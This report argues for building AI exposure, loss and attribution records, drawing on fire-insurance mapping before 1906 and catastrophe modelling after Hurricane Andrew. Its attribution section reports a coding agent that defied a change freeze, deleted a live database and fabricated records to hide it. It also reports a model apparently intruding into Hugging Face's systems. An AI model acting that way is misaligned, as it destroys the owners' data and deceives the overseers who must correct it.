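# Building AI incident and exposure data systems before a defining disaster

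## What exposure data, loss data and attribution are

Exposure data are records of which things could suffer or cause harm, where they are, how many there are and what they depend on. Loss data are records of past harm, with its date, victim, cost and cause. Attribution means establishing, after an event, whose system was involved, why the system acted as it did and how much of the harm it caused.

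Insurers depend on exposure data and loss data, but they often built these records only after a large loss had shown what was missing. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer customers, change software and move money, and some have caused losses. The question is which exposure, loss and attribution records exist for AI now, and which would be missing after a disaster.

An AI model is a trained program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system built on a model that takes an instruction in ordinary language, forms a plan and acts on it with little or no human oversight. A provider is a company that develops a model or agent and supplies it to others, and a deployer is the business or public body that uses it. One company can be both, and often another firm between the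 provider and the deployer builds an agent on a model it rents.

### How an insurer prices a risk

An insurer sells a policy before it knows how much the claims will cost. To estimate that cost, it needs a unit for counting what it insures. Actuaries, who do the mathematics of insurance, call this unit an exposure. In home insurance, an exposure is one house insured for one year. Frequency is the number of claims divided by the number of exposures, and severity is the average cost of a claim.

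Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook for actuaries, give the example of an insurer with 2 million exposures, 100,000 claims and $300 million of losses. Frequency is 5 percent and severity is $3,000, so that

expected loss per exposure = frequency × severity = 0.05 × $3,000 = $150.

The average customer in the example pays $200, because the premium also has to cover claims handling, the insurer's other expenses and its profit. Separating frequency from severity is useful because they change for different reasons. Better brakes lower the frequency of car claims, while more expensive spare parts raise their severity.

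For car accidents, past losses are a good guide to both numbers. The NAIC's *Catastrophe Modeling Primer* (2024), a draft guide from the association of US state insurance regulators, says this requires enough data and past events that reliably predict future claims. A car insurer sees thousands of collisions a year, and next year's drivers and roads will be much like last year's. It still has to make modest adjustments for inflation, new laws and changes in its mix of customers.

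Rare, large events meet neither condition. Suppose a certain flood has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year and would cost $10 billion, or an average of $100 million a year over the long run. An insurer with 20 years of records has about an 82 percent chance of finding no such flood in them. If it finds none and relies on those records alone, it will charge nothing for the risk. If the records happen to contain one flood, the average is $500 million a year, which is five times too high. Something similar happened with wildfire. According to a study by the actuarial firm Milliman, cited by the NAIC, prices based on loss history were probably too low before 2017 and may have been too high after the extreme fire seasons that followed.

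A longer loss history would include more floods, but its older records would reflect conditions that have since changed. *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management* (Clark, 1986) gives the example of the 1906 San Francisco earthquake, which caused $364 million in losses. Adjusted for inflation, that was $4.5 billion in 1985 dollars, yet some estimates of the losses from the same earthquake in the 1980s exceeded $30 billion. Most of the difference came from where people had settled and what they had built since 1906, which the original loss records could not show.

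With AI, even small and common losses have this second problem. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300 percent in 2025, and that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. They expect actuarial models built on past claims to lag behind permanently. Severity also varies widely. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, cites the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's invented refund policy cost Air Canada alongside the $1.5 billion that the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. CSIS treats these as results of a single kind of failure, but they plainly came from different kinds. That makes pricing harder still, because an average across different kinds of failure would not be the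 right price for any one of them.

### Why a count of losses needs exposure data beside it

A file of fire claims lists only the houses that burned. Exposure data also cover the houses that did not, which are needed to calculate how often houses burn. Loss data are also incomplete at any given moment because some harm has not yet been reported. Werner and Modlin note that an insurer's reported losses may not match the total it eventually pays for many years.

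The same holds for AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or broke the limits set for it. Take an invented case, in which an agent-hour is one agent at work for one hour:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 40 | 60 | up by half |
| Agent-hours | 10 million | 30 million | tripled |
| Incidents per million agent-hours | 4 | 2 | down by half |

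Someone who has only the incident list concludes that agents are becoming more dangerous, while someone who can also divide incidents by hours of use concludes that each hour has become safer. The number of people harmed probably did go up, and an insurer or a hospital has to deal with all of them, but a regulator deciding whether safeguards work needs the rate.

A single total of hours can also mislead. Suppose that in the first year every agent handled payments. In the second year, payment agents again worked 10 million hours and had 55 of the incidents, while agents drafting letters worked the other 20 million hours and had 5. The incident rate for payments rose from 4 to 5.5 per million hours, even though the overall rate halved. Useful exposure data must therefore show what the agents were doing as well as how long they ran.

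Differences in reporting distort the comparison further. If half of the first year's incidents went unreported and all of the second year's were reported, the true counts were 80 and 60, and the improvement is larger than it looks. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a raw count mixes people's readiness to report, the amount of use and the harm per unit of use.

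They also give a real case that resembles the invented one. They estimated how many conversations US users had with chatbots about their own suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and how many of these were harmful, meaning that the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. Harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. All conversations on the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from about 60 percent to about 33 percent.

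These figures are rough because they rest on percentages that OpenAI published about its own product, ChatGPT, and that Mengesha and colleagues applied to every other chatbot. Once they allowed for the uncertainty, they estimated only a 59 percent probability that use was growing while harm per conversation fell. Better calculations would not help much, because usage figures for most kinds of AI harm either do not exist or are not public.

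The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Ratemaking* (2001) says that the number of products in use might be the most suitable measure of exposure for product liability insurance, but that insurers could generally never determine it. A toaster maker, for example, does not know how many of the toasters it has sold are still in use. An AI provider can, at least in principle, count every use of a model that runs on its own computers, though not of models that people download and run themselves. Insurers do not necessarily receive these counts. According to CSIS, a mid-2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance market, found that insurers collected little data on their customers' use of AI when they wrote policies.

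### Accumulation and catastrophe models

Accumulation is the build-up of insured losses that one event could trigger together because they share a place, a supplier or a model. Ten thousand houses scattered over a continent can produce the same claims in every ordinary year as ten thousand on one stretch of coast. Before a hurricane, an insurer can tell the two portfolios apart only if it has recorded where the houses are.

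Insurers estimate such losses with a catastrophe model, a program that simulates many possible events against exposure data to work out how often losses of each size will occur. According to the NAIC, the program uses each property's location, construction and insured value, along with policy terms such as deductibles. It does not use the properties' past claims. It calculates a loss for every simulated event, and from these an average annual loss and a set of probabilities, such as a 1 percent chance that a single event next year will cost the insurer more than $100 million. If an address or building type is missing, the program fills in an assumption, which makes the result less certain.

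A similar program for AI would need data on who depends on which model. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80 percent of deployments, so a defect in one provider's model could reach thousands of insured businesses at once. The program would also need a measure of severity comparable to wind speed. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) notes that a hurricane comes from outside the insured businesses and does damage in proportion to a force that instruments can measure, whereas a faulty update to a shared AI model has no obvious scale of severity.

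The exercise is still possible without a scale. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Proposed Revision of Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 39* (2026), a draft rule for US actuaries, counts cyber attacks as catastrophes. It describes scenario analysis, in which an actuary works through one imagined event, as commonly used when historical data are insufficient. An actuary could do the same for the failure of a widely used AI model, but even one such scenario requires a list of the businesses that would fail with the model.

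### The three questions of attribution

Exposure and loss data describe whole populations of houses or agents. After a particular event, the victim, the insurer and the court need to find out whose system acted, why it acted, and how much of the harm would not have happened without it. An investigator may be able to answer one of these questions but not the others.

It is much harder to tell whose system acted when an agent arrives over the internet than when a company's own chatbot misinforms a customer. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems. According to CSIS, OpenAI did not acknowledge until five days later that the intruder was one of its own models. A victim's records show what happened on its own machines, but someone usually has to match them with another party's records to identify the system behind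 it. A provider, an agent's developer, a deployer and the person who typed the instruction may all have played a part, so there can be several parties to name.

Attribution also means establishing why an agent failed. Trout and colleagues list one incident among the common failures of agents. A coding agent from the software company Replit, under orders to freeze all changes, deleted a live database and then made up about 4,000 records to cover the deletion. It was clear whose agent it was, but a deletion like this can have several causes. The model may have disregarded a clear instruction, the instruction may never have reached the model, an attacker may have planted other instructions in a file that the agent read, or someone may have given the agent permissions it should never have had. The database is missing in all four cases, but the culprit, the repair and often the insurance policy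 differ. Some insurers may wish to exclude losses that begin with a failure at the model's provider, and Trout and colleagues argue that they cannot enforce such an exclusion without logs adequate for an investigation.

Estimating how much harm an AI system added requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Suppose a company's agent approves $5 million of fraudulent invoices in a year. If the clerks who did the job before let through $2 million a year, and would have continued to do so, the agent is responsible for about $3 million of extra loss. If they let through $6 million, the company is better off with the agent, even though every invoice it wrongly approved would still appear in a list of AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues likewise say that a full analysis has to subtract the harm that AI prevents by displacing other causes. The company can make this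 comparison only if it recorded how much fraud the clerks let through before the agent took over.

### Records that cannot be made afterwards

Investigators can produce some evidence after the event by interviewing the people involved, surveying the damage, adding up the repair bills and asking customers what they lost. They can even recover some of the missing exposure data for a house, because the foundations, property tax records and old photographs usually survive a storm. Such evidence gets worse with time, but investigators can still collect it if they start late.

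Other records can only be made before or during the event. For AI, the most important are the activity log, the exact version of the model that was running, and the amount of use at the time. The activity log is a time-stamped record of what an agent took in, what it put out and which tools it used. An interview cannot replace the log, because the employee can repeat the instruction they gave the agent but did not see the hundreds of files and web pages it may have read before making its mistake.

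An investigator learns little from rerunning the agent once, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. Many reruns could let the investigator estimate how often the model makes the mistake, but only with the original model version, input, tools and permissions. If the provider has replaced the model and kept no copy, the test measures a different system.

The line between the two kinds of record is somewhat blurred. Invoices kept for accounting can roughly show how much a customer used an agent, and a bank's ledger shows where the money went even if the agent kept no log. These substitutes are most useful for estimating the size of the harm and least useful for explaining why the agent acted. How long companies keep their records matters as much as whether they make them, because a log that has been routinely deleted is as unavailable as one that was never made.

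Even when a record survives, the people who need it may not be able to get it. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions. OpenAI had not agreed by the time CSIS published its account, and Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI that might have required it to provide the log.

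## City fires: insurers' maps and surveys before San Francisco burned in 1906

American fire insurers built one of the first large collections of exposure data. By 1906 a New York underwriter, the employee who decides which risks an insurer accepts, could look up the walls, height and use of a shop in a distant city. The insurers' engineers had also warned San Francisco six months before it burned that its luck in avoiding a major fire would not last. Because the city burned despite the records and the warning, the case tests how much good records can do by themselves.

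### How large fires ruined insurers

In the early nineteenth century most American fire insurers sold policies only in their own city. The local merchants who ran them could walk over and inspect a building before insuring it. They knew each risk well, but one fire could reach all their customers at once.

In 1835 a fire destroyed New York's business district and bankrupted 23 of the city's 26 local fire insurers, according to Baranoff, a historian of American insurance. *Fifty Years of a Civilizing Force* (Brearley, 1916), an authorised history of the insurers' trade association, gives the number as 18, which would still be more than two-thirds of them.

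Insurers responded by selling through agents in many cities. But agents earned a commission on every policy, so they had little reason to turn down a risky building, and staff at head office were now too far away to inspect it themselves.

Spreading the business did not help an insurer whose premiums were too low. Competition had pushed prices down to what ordinary years cost, with nothing set aside for the fire that might destroy a city once in a generation. When Chicago burned in 1871, about 200 insurers were doing business there. The fire bankrupted 68 of them, and policyholders received about 40 percent of what they were owed. Baranoff's figures for later fires are much better:

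| Fire | Insured losses | Insurers that failed or suspended business | Share of claims paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 1871 | $90–100 million | 68 | about 40% |
| Boston, 1872 | over $50 million | 32 | about 70% |
| Baltimore, 1904 | $55 million | a few Maryland companies | 90% |
| San Francisco, 1906 | about two-thirds of $350 million | 20, some only for a time | about 90% |

The Baltimore figure is doubtful, since Brearley puts the insurers' loss there at only some $30 million.

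### What a Sanborn map showed

Around 1850, George T. Hope, secretary of a New York insurance company, hired an engineer to map part of the city and formed a committee of insurance officials to decide what the map should include. Mapmakers followed the committee's standards for a century or more, according to the Library of Congress' *Introduction to the Sanborn Map Collection*. The surveyor D. A. Sanborn founded his own mapping company in 1867, and it gradually absorbed most of its competitors.

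Sanborn maps usually had a scale of 50 feet to the inch, large enough to show the outline of every building. Pink meant brick and yellow meant wood. Numbers showed how many storeys a building had, and letters showed its use, such as D for a dwelling or S for a store. According to the guide to the Library of Congress' *Sanborn Maps*, a break in a line marked a doorway or passage, and a line running past the edge of a building showed how high its fire wall rose above the roof. The maps also showed hydrants, alarm boxes, water mains and, according to Library of Congress (2021), the dimensions of the mains. Maps of larger towns often came with a report on water pressure and the fire department.

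Details like these could decide whether a fire stayed in one building. Brearley tells of a young underwriter in Boston who admired a row of massive granite buildings until an older colleague took him up to the roof, where a wooden mansard, a steep-sided attic storey, ran the length of the row with no partitions. The colleague refused to insure the buildings, and such roofs later helped to spread the fire of 1872. Sanborn's surveyors could mark a mansard with a dashed line.

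Sanborn kept its maps current by issuing new editions. Publishers also printed correction slips to paste over the parts that had changed. A Chicago atlas of 1891 came with some, but Sanborn made them routine only around 1920, so in 1906 a sheet could easily be some years out of date. This mattered because customers relied on the maps without examining the properties themselves, as the company reminded its surveyors.

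An insurer could use the map to limit how much it insured in one place. Companies rarely covered more than $10,000 on one property, or even on one block, according to Baranoff. For example, an insurer with a limit of $10,000 per block might already have covered a brick store for $4,000 and the warehouse behind it for $3,500 when an agent sent in an application for $5,000 on a wooden hotel. The map would show that all three buildings were on the same block, and the insurer's list of policies would show that it had only $2,500 left to offer. The hotel's owner would have to get the rest from other insurers. Splitting coverage this way was normal, and a single commercial building might have 20 or more insurers.

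A limit on coverage per block works well if the fire stops at the street. The San Francisco fire burned about 520 blocks, and an insurer with $10,000 on each would have owed $5.2 million. Someone had to study the whole city to judge how many blocks one fire might burn.

### The National Board of Fire Underwriters

That task fell to the National Board of Fire Underwriters, which 75 insurers had founded in 1866, mainly to stop undercutting one another. For a while the Board had real power over cities. In 1874, less than three years after the great fire, it sent two men to inspect Chicago. They found firemen who never drilled, building inspectors hampered by politics, and blocks of wooden houses connected by open spaces underneath. The Board demanded six reforms, including a stricter building law and a better water supply, and set a deadline of October 1. When the city missed it, the member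 companies stopped selling insurance there. By late November Chicago had done enough for the Board to lift the boycott.

The Board soon lost this power. Its high premiums attracted cheaper competitors, members stopped keeping to its rates, and in 1877 they voted to leave prices to local boards of agents. Many states also turned against price-fixing by insurers, and Baranoff reports that 19 had passed laws against it by 1906. The National Board moved to collecting statistics, setting technical standards and giving advice.

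The Baltimore fire of 1904 alarmed the insurers because it gutted buildings they had believed were fireproof. The Board appointed a Committee of Twenty, whose engineers had studied 55 large cities by May 1906 at a cost of $183,635. According to Brearley, their advice persuaded 42 of these cities, not including San Francisco, to spend more than $37 million on fire protection. Some of the 42 would probably have spent part of this money anyway, but Brearley, who wrote with the Board's help, does not estimate how much.

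### The warning of October 1905

A 1907 United States Geological Survey (USGS) study of the disaster gives the fullest account of what the engineers told San Francisco. The engineers classed 2.2 percent of buildings in the crowded business district as fireproof, 68.3 percent as brick with wooden joists and 29.5 percent as wooden-framed. The often-repeated figure of 90 percent wooden buildings is for the whole city. The business district looked much safer than it was. Its brick buildings had wooden floors and unprotected windows, almost none had sprinklers, and even the fireproof ones stood among buildings that would burn.

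The engineers thought the city had enough water for its current needs, but that faults in the distribution pipes could well cause the supply to fail locally in an emergency. They recommended a separate set of mains for fighting fires, and enough valves in the business district that a single break would never cut off more than 500 feet of pipe. They praised the fire department and found the building code mostly satisfactory, but the city had only four inspectors to enforce it. They concluded that San Francisco had defied all experience "by not burning up", and that the firemen could not hold off the inevitable fire for ever.

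On April 18, 1906, an earthquake struck the city, and about 50 fires broke out within three hours. They burned for three days and destroyed some 25,000 buildings. The USGS attributed at least 85 percent of the total damage to fire.

It is less clear how much of this the engineers had foreseen. In an early comment reprinted in the Building Code Resource Library's *Fire Protection History Part 43.00* (2011), fire engineers said that nobody could have predicted the loss of the water supply, although the Committee of Twenty had clearly pointed out the risk of a great fire. That seems about right, since the committee's engineers had expected pipes to fail in places but had not predicted that an earthquake would break mains across the city.

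Experts also disagreed about whether water would have saved the city. A committee of engineers reported in May 1906 that reservoirs inside San Francisco held 80 million gallons that firemen could not use because the mains had broken (Guardians of the City, *Spring to Water Supply is Reported to Have Always Been Insufficient*, 1906). The committee thought this would have been enough to check the fire. The USGS doubted it, arguing that no fire department could have handled so many fires at once among such buildings.

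### Why the warning changed so little

San Francisco had six months to act on the survey, which was too short to lay a new system of mains. Even after the fire, the city took more than eight months to order plans for one. But the fire chief had already made similar complaints in an 1895 report, reproduced by Guardians of the City, in which he blamed heavy losses on a lack of water, pressure and hydrants.

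A greater obstacle was that nobody who had the information could also order the repairs. The Spring Valley Water Company, a private firm that had been quarrelling with the city for years, owned the pipes. The city could hire more building inspectors, but it could not simply rebuild the company's water system. The National Board could no longer threaten a boycott as it had in Chicago. Owners of insured buildings also had less reason to press for change. In 1916 the zoologist Maynard Metcalf, quoted by the Richmond Fed, complained that fire insurance had removed the individual's motive for preventing fires.

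Insurers were always free to sell less insurance in San Francisco, so a lack of authority does not explain everything. Brearley tells of a company president who had mislaid his copies of the survey and asked for another when news of the fire arrived. After reading its warning, he said that heeding it would have saved his company a vast sum, and that the company might now be insolvent. Brearley does not name him, so nobody can check the story. If it is true, at least one insurer paid for the survey and never used it for its own decisions.

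The survey's success should also be discounted somewhat. Brearley lists other cities that burned after the Board's engineers had warned them, including Salem, Massachusetts, in 1914, but he does not count the cities that received equally severe warnings and did not burn. Without that number, nobody can tell how well the engineers distinguished dangerous cities from the rest.

### Who paid after the fire

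Policyholders made about 150,000 claims on 243 companies. Twenty of the companies (8 percent) suspended business, compared with about a third of the insurers in Chicago in 1871. A later state commission, quoted by Brearley, found that the fire ruined three of the largest insurers in Illinois. Two disappeared, and the third survived because its shareholders replaced its lost assets with their own money.

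Historians' totals differ slightly. Baranoff says insurers paid $225 million, or around 90 percent of what they owed, which implies claims of about $250 million. Brearley puts the claims at about $220 million, and 90 percent of that would be just under $200 million.

Some insurers argued that the earthquake, not the fire, had damaged the buildings. Lloyd's of London stayed out of this dispute. According to PropertyCasualty360's *1906 San Francisco earthquake shook up the insurance industry worldwide* (2006), the Lloyd's underwriter Cuthbert Heath cabled an order to pay every policyholder in full. The article's figure of more than $50 million for Lloyd's payments comes from a Lloyd's spokesman. It looks high because the same spokesman said British underwriters together had a little over a fifth of the city's insurance, which would be roughly the same sum, and several large British companies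 besides Lloyd's sold fire insurance in America.

A Sanborn map could help only partly with such disputes. Over 80 percent of the city's supposedly fireproof safes failed, and many owners lost their papers. An insurer's copy of the map in New York or Hartford was safe from the fire and still showed a building's size and materials. But only someone who had seen the building between the earthquake and the fire could say whether its walls were still standing when the flames arrived.

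The fire wiped out all the underwriting profit, meaning premiums minus claims and expenses, that American fire insurers had made since 1860. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) correctly limits this popular claim to underwriting profit. From 1860 through 1906, the companies collected $4.29 billion in premiums and lost $79.7 million on underwriting, just under 2 percent of premiums. These figures leave out the interest the companies earned on their investments, which helped them survive.

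The maps helped keep insurers solvent, because a company could not limit how much it insured on each block without knowing what stood there. Baranoff gives more weight to price. After 1880 the local boards kept premiums high enough to cover an occasional burned city, and they also inspected buildings and shared what they learned. Better data, higher premiums and wider spreading of risk arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate.

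### Codes and loss statistics

San Francisco eventually built the separate fire mains. Watt (1907) describes the plans, which the city engineer began after a January 1907 ordinance. The National Board had published a model building code in 1905 and sent it free to officials in every city of 5,000 people or more, and it later issued revised editions. Baranoff credits better construction and firefighting with ending the giant city fires. The insurers' surveys and codes probably contributed, although the cities had to pass the laws and pay for the pipes.

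Insurers had maps before they had pooled loss data. Individual companies knew what their own fires had cost, but those were only a small part of the country's losses. In 1911 New York began to require uniform statistics on premiums and losses. Every major insurer did business there, so the whole industry needed a common way of classifying buildings. The National Board created its Actuarial Bureau in 1914 to pool the figures.

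By 1916 the Bureau was receiving about 2,000 loss reports a day and transferring them to punched cards. The pooled records soon revealed that a man had insured the same property with two companies, telling each that it was his only insurer, and then claimed from both. The Bureau's larger aim was to calculate fire losses in each class of property as a share of the amount insured, but it could not do so yet because companies were reporting their losses without the total value they insured in each class.

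## Hurricane Andrew, 1992: how catastrophe models displaced loss history

When American insurers began to cover windstorm damage in the 1930s, they tracked their exposure much as they had for fire, by sticking a pin in a map for each building they insured and trying not to insure too many on one stretch of coast. Most companies had stopped doing this by the 1960s and 1970s, according to Churney and Ma (2012), who worked for the modelling firm AIR Worldwide. The work was slow, and there were few storms to justify it.

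Hurricane Andrew struck Florida on August 24, 1992, and cost insurers about $15.5 billion, roughly twice what many of them had thought any hurricane could cost. Insurers could have anticipated losses this large with a program that had been available for five years, but most did not use it, and those that did doubted its results.

### What insurers knew on August 23, 1992

Insurers judged hurricane risk mainly from their own past claims, which came from an unusually quiet period. No disaster anywhere had cost them more than $1 billion until Hurricane Hugo, which hit South Carolina in 1989 and cost about $4 billion. In Insurance & Technology's *Catastrophe Modelers Credit Hurricane Andrew with Jump-Starting Business*, AIR's founder, Karen Clark, recalls that insurers thought Charleston, near where Hugo landed, was a big enough city to judge future storms by. They settled on $7 billion as the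 most a hurricane could cost them.

Meanwhile, Churney and Ma report that population density on the southeast Atlantic coast rose by 75 percent between 1970 and 1990. Insured property values on Florida's coast rose by 54 percent between 1988 and 1993, according to Stipp's *A New Way to Bet on Disasters* (1997).

Insurers typically tracked this growth by premium income rather than by adding up the value of the property they covered, as Clark explains in Claims Journal's *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew* (2017). Premium income is a poor substitute because an insurer that halves its price and sells twice as many policies collects the same premium with twice as much property at risk. Clark had already warned in her 1986 paper that a run of years without a storm could lead insurers to cut prices on a dangerous coast, much as fire insurers had done before Chicago burned.

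Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, knew even less, because insurers typically sent them no exposure data. According to Stipp, many reinsurers had still agreed to cover hurricane losses with no upper limit, because experts in the mid-1980s had estimated the worst-case loss at less than $10 billion.

Clark told Business Insurance that right after the storm, insurers could provide only a total for each county. Andrew came ashore about 20 miles south of downtown Miami, but both places were in Dade County, so the county total could not show whether an insurer's houses were in the storm's path or well to the north.

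### AIR's estimate and the final loss

Clark founded Applied Insurance Research, later AIR Worldwide, in 1987, a year after publishing her method. The idea of simulating natural disasters by computer was older, and her paper cites a 1975 monograph on the subject by Don Friedman. By 1992 AIR had about 30 clients, and its program included Florida hurricanes that would cost insurers more than $40 billion. *In Nature's Casino* (Lewis, 2007) describes a talk in the late 1980s in which Clark told underwriters at Lloyd's of London that one storm could cost more than $30 billion, and nobody asked a question.

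Four hours after Andrew's landfall, Clark knew only the storm's path and strength, but her program already held the property values she needed to estimate the loss. She faxed insurers a figure of about $13 billion, which outraged many of them. According to Lewis, people at Lloyd's were saying the loss could not exceed $6 billion, and one caller laughed that the storm had hit only some mobile homes and an Air Force base. AIR's own clients did not believe the number either, and Clark says it took about nine months to sink in.

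Accounts differ on whether $13 billion was AIR's best guess or the top of its range. If it was the best guess, it was 16 percent too low, which is still very good for an estimate made in a morning. Clark had also warned that the loss would be higher if builders had ignored the building code, and officials had not strictly enforced it.

Lewis reports that the $15.5 billion exceeded all the premiums insurers had ever collected in Dade County. At least 11 insurers became insolvent, according to the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund's *2025 Annual Report*. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) also cites an industry count of at least 16, which includes failures in 1993. State Farm's home insurance company lost $4 billion and survived only because its parent company put in emergency capital.

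*Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (Clark, 1992) argued that Andrew's losses should not have surprised anyone. Andrew's winds were nearly the same as Hugo's, but Dade County alone had more than half as many people as all of South Carolina. The comparison is somewhat weaker now because the National Hurricane Center later raised Andrew to Category 5, the highest class. Still, a modest difference in wind seems unlikely to explain most of the fourfold difference in losses.

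### How a hurricane model works

Clark's 1986 paper sets out most of the steps still used in catastrophe modelling. The first is to build an event set, a long list of possible storms with a frequency for each. To build hers, Clark used weather records from 1900 to 1985, when 113 hurricanes hit the United States. She fitted probability distributions to the number of storms per year and to their landfall location, central pressure, size, speed and direction. Her program then drew 2,000 years of simulated storms from these distributions.

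Several stretches of coast had no hurricane in the 86 years of records. Clark averaged the counts along neighbouring stretches so that these places would still have a realistic chance of a storm in the model. The method still depends on the history of weather, which modellers can combine with data on today's houses. People who model terrorism or AI losses have no comparable record to start from.

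For each storm, Clark's program then calculated the wind speed in every affected ZIP code (the American postcode) from the area's distance to the storm's strongest winds and the hours since landfall. She had designed the program for more detailed property data than most insurers could supply in 1992.

The program then estimates the damage to each building. Suppose an insurer's exposure data include a wooden house that would cost $200,000 to rebuild, and a simulated storm brings winds of 120 miles an hour to its ZIP code. The program looks up a damage function, which gives the average share of a building's value that winds of each speed destroy. These functions come from engineers' studies and are adjusted for a building's materials and age. If the function gives 15 percent for this house, the program estimates repairs at $30,000. It then applies the policy terms. With a deductible of $4,000,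 the insurer pays $26,000.

The program repeats this for every property and every storm, and the totals form a distribution of losses. Clark describes a hypothetical insurer covering about $7.2 billion of property. Its hurricane losses average $9 million a year, though in most years it loses much less. It has a 20 percent chance of losing more than $10 million in a year and a 1 percent chance of losing more than $118 million.

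Claims records remained useful. Clark says that losses from later storms have allowed modellers to improve their damage functions. Modellers can do this only when they know what kind of building each claim was for.

### A worked example, and what happens when values are too low

A model with only three possible storms can show how the results depend on the property data. The numbers are invented. An annual rate of 0.01 means a storm happens once every 100 years on average.

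| Storm | Annual rate | Insured loss | Rate × loss | Loss with property recorded at 70% of its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.01 | $20 billion | $0.20 billion | $14 billion |
| Medium | 0.02 | $8 billion | $0.16 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Small | 0.05 | $2 billion | $0.10 billion | $1.4 billion |

The average annual loss is the sum of each rate multiplied by its loss:

(0.01 × $20 billion) + (0.02 × $8 billion) + (0.05 × $2 billion) = $0.46 billion.

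Storms costing $8 billion or more happen at a combined rate of 0.03 a year. If storms strike independently of one another, the chance of at least one in a given year is

1 − e^(−0.03) ≈ 0.0296, or about 3 percent.

The large and medium storms account for 78 percent of the average annual loss, but a 20-year loss history would probably contain neither.

Now suppose the insurers have recorded every building at 70 percent of its true value, but the storms, wind speeds and damage functions are still correct. Every modelled loss is 30 percent too low, and the average annual loss falls from $0.46 billion to $0.322 billion. Insurers that bought reinsurance up to the modelled loss from the large storm would together have $14 billion of cover for a $20 billion loss.

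Errors in estimated probabilities can be even larger. The medium storm now appears to cost $5.6 billion, so only the large one still reaches $8 billion. The chance of a loss that size seems to be 1 percent a year when it is about 3 percent.

Deductibles can also increase the error. If the insurer had recorded the wooden house at $140,000 instead of $200,000, the program would estimate $21,000 of damage and a payment of $17,000. That is 35 percent below the true payment of $26,000, because the deductible stays at $4,000 while the estimated damage falls.

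Values that were right when an insurer recorded them also go out of date. Clark estimated in 2017 that a repeat of Andrew would cost insurers about $50 billion, mostly because there was more property and building costs had risen. By 2026 her current firm, Karen Clark & Company, put the figure at $70 billion, while two other modelling firms estimated roughly $100 billion.

### Who made insurers report their property

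Reinsurers acted first, demanding immediately after Andrew that each insurer report at least the total value it covered in each county. They were in a strong position to insist because some insurers were so anxious for cover that they bid up the price of catastrophe reinsurance by as much as 100 percent. Within a few years insurers could provide totals by ZIP code, and from the 2000s American insurers could supply geocoded data, the map coordinates of individual properties.

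New competitors added to the pressure. Investors put $4 billion into eight new reinsurers in Bermuda. Before agreeing to a deal, at least two of them, Renaissance Re and CAT Ltd., ran several catastrophe models to check whether it would leave them with too much property in the path of a single storm. They could not have checked this from premium totals.

Rating agencies, which grade insurers' financial strength, also began to require estimates of catastrophe losses, as did boards of directors and policymakers. An insurer that wanted a good rating now needed exposure data to produce these estimates.

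After Andrew, Florida required insurers by law to report the value of the homes they covered. Insurers had announced plans to cancel 844,000 policies after the storm, according to American Banker's *Florida creates hurricane claims fund that could secure debt*. In November 1993 the legislature limited such cancellations and created the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, a state body that reimburses insurers for part of their losses from large hurricanes. The law as it stood in 1998, published in the Florida Legislature's *Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund*, required insurers to contract with the Fund in order to sell home insurance in the state. By September 1 each insurer had to report the value of the homes it covered on June 30, broken down by ZIP code. The Fund charged a price per $1,000 of that value, set according to location.

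This arrangement gives insurers a reason to report low values. An insurer that understates its property by 30 percent pays 30 percent less. Under the current rules, it also qualifies for reimbursement at a lower level of losses, but its maximum reimbursement shrinks too. Understating would therefore benefit the insurer after a moderate hurricane but hurt it after an extreme one. The law has allowed the Fund to examine insurers' records since 1999, according to the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund's *2024 Annual Report*. In 2025, the Fund had 138 member companies and carried out 88 examinations of exposure data.

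The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund's *2026 Data Call Instruction Sheet* (2026) shows how specific such a duty can be. Insurers must report details including construction type, year built, roof shape, and window and door protection. At least 95 percent of the insured value must have a valid ZIP code. The reporting system compares each file with the previous year's, and insurers must explain large changes. Two company officers must sign. A company that has to correct its data pays $1,000, or $2,000 if an examination found the problem. These sums are small for an insurer, so the examinations probably do more than the fees to encourage accurate reporting.

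The insured value of property in these reports grew from $747 billion in 1995–96 to about $3.6 trillion in 2025–26, partly because of inflation. The Fund's record of Florida's exposure is incomplete because the Fund stopped covering non-residential commercial property, such as offices and shops, in 1995. Florida law also keeps the reports confidential.

### Florida's commission for reviewing models

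Florida also had to decide which models to trust. Home insurers were using them to justify large price increases, and Bill Nelson, the state's insurance commissioner, vowed not to let consumers "become hostage to a computer". The legislature had created a panel of experts in 1995 to review the models. According to the Florida Legislature's *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology* (2025), the panel now has 12 members, including actuaries, a meteorologist, a structural engineer and the state's consumer advocate.

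An insurer asking for a new rate for home insurance must use a method or model that the commission has accepted, and it may not adjust the model to get a more convenient result. Modelling firms can show the commission their trade secrets in closed meetings. This allows some outside scrutiny, but customers still cannot inspect everything that goes into their premiums.

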